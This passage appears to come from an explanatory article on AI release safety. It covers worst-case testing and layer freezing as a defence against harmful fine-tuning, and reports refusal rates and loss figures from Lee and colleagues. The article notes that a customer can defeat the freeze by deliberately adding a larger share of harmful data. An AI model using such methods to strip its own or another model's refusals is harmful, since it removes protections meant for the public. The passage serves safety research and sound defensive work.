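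Worst-case testing helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level. They think safe releases will then require new methods, including ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and investment in protecting society against biological and computer attacks.

### Where protecting located parts still helps

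Layer freezing can't protect released weights, but it can still help a provider whose customers accidentally include a few harmful examples in their data.

Lee and colleagues consider this mixed case the realistic one, since a provider can discard a model trained only on harmful data. In their test with 5% harmful data, the frozen model still learned the customer's task, and its average loss on new examples of that task fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56. The protection fails when the share of harmful data is higher, so a customer can defeat it by deliberately adding more.

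A provider could honestly make a safety claim limited to the conditions tested. For the Llama model that Lee and colleagues tested, the provider could say that freezing layers 0 to 17 kept refusal between 74% and 92% in three runs of fine-tuning on 100 examples, five of them harmful. The claim would also include the training method and length, and the results for an unfrozen model. For a larger dataset, the provider would have to run the test again.

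If a freeze fails on the provider's servers, the provider may only need to do another training run, as long as its tests catch the failure before customers use the model.
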